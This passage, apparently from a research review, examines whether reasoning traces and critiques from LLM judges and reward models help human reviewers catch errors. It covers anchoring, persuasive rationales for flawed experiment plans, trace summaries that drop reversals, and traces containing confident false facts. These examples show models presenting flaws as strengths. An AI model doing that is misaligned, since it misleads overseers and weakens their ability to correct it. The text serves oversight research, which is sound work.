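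ChatGPT-5.1 gave the paper an 8 based on its own critique, while people who read the same critique gave the paper a 5 or a 6. A critique can therefore influence readers without leading them to its author's rating.

*Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2026) warns of a "rubber-stamp effect", in which people short of time approve whatever the model proposes. The paper suggests that experts decide beforehand what information a good answer must contain, and that the model only look for it. This prevents the model from setting the standard, though reviewers could still miss its mistakes in applying it.

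### Persuasive reasons for the wrong choice

Anchoring does the most harm when the model is wrong and its reasons sound good. In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) got many such reasons from models by testing them on plans for machine learning experiments. They took plans from published papers and made a second version of each with one planted flaw, typically by changing about 2% of the text. Models had to pick the sounder plan, and got credit only if they picked it whichever plan was shown first. Claude Opus 5 did so on 77.9% of the 1,858 pairs, compared with 25% for random guessing.

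When models chose the flawed plan, their traces sometimes described the flaw as a strength. In one case, the image captions in the altered plan leaked information that the method should not have had. The trace identified the leak but gave its disclosure as a reason to prefer the plan. In another case, the altered plan followed common practice, and the trace treated this as evidence that the plan was sound, although the practice was wrong for that experiment. Traces also repeated the altered plan's own justifications.

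A human reviewer could easily accept such reasons, because openness, detail and standard methods are usually signs of careful work. Checking the reasons against the plan wouldn't help much. The plan does disclose the leak, so the reason is true, and the mistake is counting that disclosure as a strength. This is a problem for the argument that people can rely on reasons they can check.

The study did not test whether the rationales persuade people. Its human validators, who had graduate training in machine learning, judged only whether the planted flaws were real. They estimated that 86% of the pairs were valid. They reviewed 79 pairs that three leading models had all failed and found no clear flaw in 27 of them, so some of the apparently bad reasons may be defensible.

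The models' contradictions could help reviewers. In one pair, a model called the exclusion of certain failures a "red flag" when the altered plan came second, but praised the same exclusion when that plan came first. When a model chose correctly in only one order, its reasons for the correct choice usually identified the planted flaw (in 92% of cases for Claude Opus 4.6). A reviewer who saw critiques from both orders would therefore often see the right objection, along with a warning that the model's judgment was uncertain, but would have twice as much text to read.

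In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) point out that experiments on human oversight usually measure whether the judge makes the right decision about a solution and rarely check whether the judge found the real error. A reviewer who rejects a bad answer for an invented reason therefore counts as a success. Their datasets, which cover medicine, mathematics, science, coding and the constructed language Lojban, include expert notes on where flawed solutions go wrong. Researchers could use these notes to test whether critiques lead people to the real error or just make them more suspicious.

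### Long traces and their summaries

A critique can be a few sentences long, but a full reasoning trace is often too long for a busy reviewer. In *R3*, Anugraha, Tang and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on traces from DeepSeek-R1 and found that about 20% of the traces were wordy or repetitive. They had GPT-4.1 mini shorten any training example longer than 4,096 tokens, which is roughly 3,000 English words and takes more than ten minutes to read.

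They then rated a sample of the traces and summaries from 1 to 3. The 93 traces averaged 2.9 for factual correctness and 2.8 for logical coherence. The 84 summaries averaged 2.8 for "faithfulness", meaning how well they kept the main reasoning of the original trace, and 2.7 for similarity of style.

These ratings are high, but five of the paper's authors gave them. The counts suggest that only one person rated each item, so we can't tell whether raters would have agreed. The sample also excluded every trace with a wrong score, and those are the traces most likely to mislead a reviewer. Nobody used the traces or summaries to make a decision, so the ratings are evidence that the text was plausible and sound, but they don't show whether it was useful.

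Even a trace with the right verdict can contain convincing errors. One published summarized trace compares two answers about the actor Raphael Sbarge. It includes the false claim, worded as if the model had looked him up, that he played Dr. Curtis Webb in the 1998 film *Blade*. Tim Guinee played that part. The trace also accepts the claim that Archie Hopper, Sbarge's character in the series *Once Upon a Time*, is Pinocchio, though he is Jiminy Cricket. The verdict still favors the answer that names a role Sbarge played. A reader who didn't know the film or the series would have no reason to doubt either claim.

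The researchers told GPT-4.1 mini to remove "redundant or unnecessary thinking loops". This may not matter to someone who only wants to know what is wrong with an answer. But a passage where the model reverses its judgment can look redundant, and removing it makes a close decision look clear. The removed passage may also be the only mention of an irrelevant cue, since reasoning models often mention a hint in their reasoning but not in their final answer. A reviewer can start with the summary, but an engineer investigating a bias needs the original trace. The researchers did not test whether people judge better with the summary or the original.

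Developers can also make critiques easier to check without shortening them. Saunders and colleagues had their model support each critique with quotations that labelers could click to find in the passage. The quotations saved labelers just under a minute per task but did not help them find more flaws. Highlighting the longest phrases that the critique and the passage shared saved almost as much time.

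### Checking the reward model

None of these studies had people use a reward model's traces to predict or correct its errors, so they don't show whether traces help an engineer or a reviewer decide when to overrule the model's verdict. Evidence that people judge the answers better with traces would not show this either.

Suppose a reward model chooses between two answers and is right with probability $p$. A reviewer accepts a share $a$ of its correct verdicts and overturns a share $o$ of its wrong ones. The accuracy of the final decisions is

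$$\text{accuracy} = p\,a + (1-p)\,o$$

Suppose a reward model is right 80% of the time. Without traces, the reviewer accepts 90% of its correct verdicts and overturns 40% of its wrong ones, so accuracy is 0.72 + 0.08 = 80%. With persuasive traces, the reviewer accepts 97% of the correct verdicts but overturns only 15% of the wrong ones, so accuracy is 0.776 + 0.03 = 80.6%. Accuracy rises slightly, but the reviewer catches less than half as many of the reward model's errors as before. Overall accuracy alone would make the traces look like a success, so researchers should report the acceptance rate $a$ and the overturn rate $o$ separately.

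For an engineer, a better test is whether reading traces helps someone predict new verdicts. A plausible trace could make those predictions worse. If the reward model in the train example actually favors longer answers, a reader who believes the trace's comments about subtraction might miss a pattern they might have noticed from the verdicts alone.

Researchers could test whether traces help reviewers by showing one group past verdicts and another group the same verdicts with their traces. Both groups would then predict the verdicts on edited pairs of responses, including some with changes to length, layout or source labels. If the group with traces did better only when the edit changed a real flaw, the traces would help people understand the reward model's good judgments but not find its biases.

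Another check is to remove the verdict and ask a reader to infer it from the reasons alone. Wang, Spinde and colleagues reversed the roles by having ChatGPT-5.1 read the paper's original human reviews without their scores. It inferred ratings of 6, 8, 6 and 8, where the reviewers had given 3, 6, 6 and 8. The researchers treat a mismatch as a reason to look more closely at the review, not as proof that the score is wrong, and ChatGPT-5.1 may be generous. For a reward model, a mismatch would mean that the trace, as the reader understands it, doesn't support the verdict, but a match would prove little because a trace written to justify a choice would also point to the winner.

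It is harder for an engineer to tell which sentence in a trace decided the verdict. Language models given the text of a solution were poor at identifying the steps that had changed its outcome, and people may be no better. For now, it is safer for engineers to use traces to form hypotheses about a reward model, then test them by editing the answers and running the model again.
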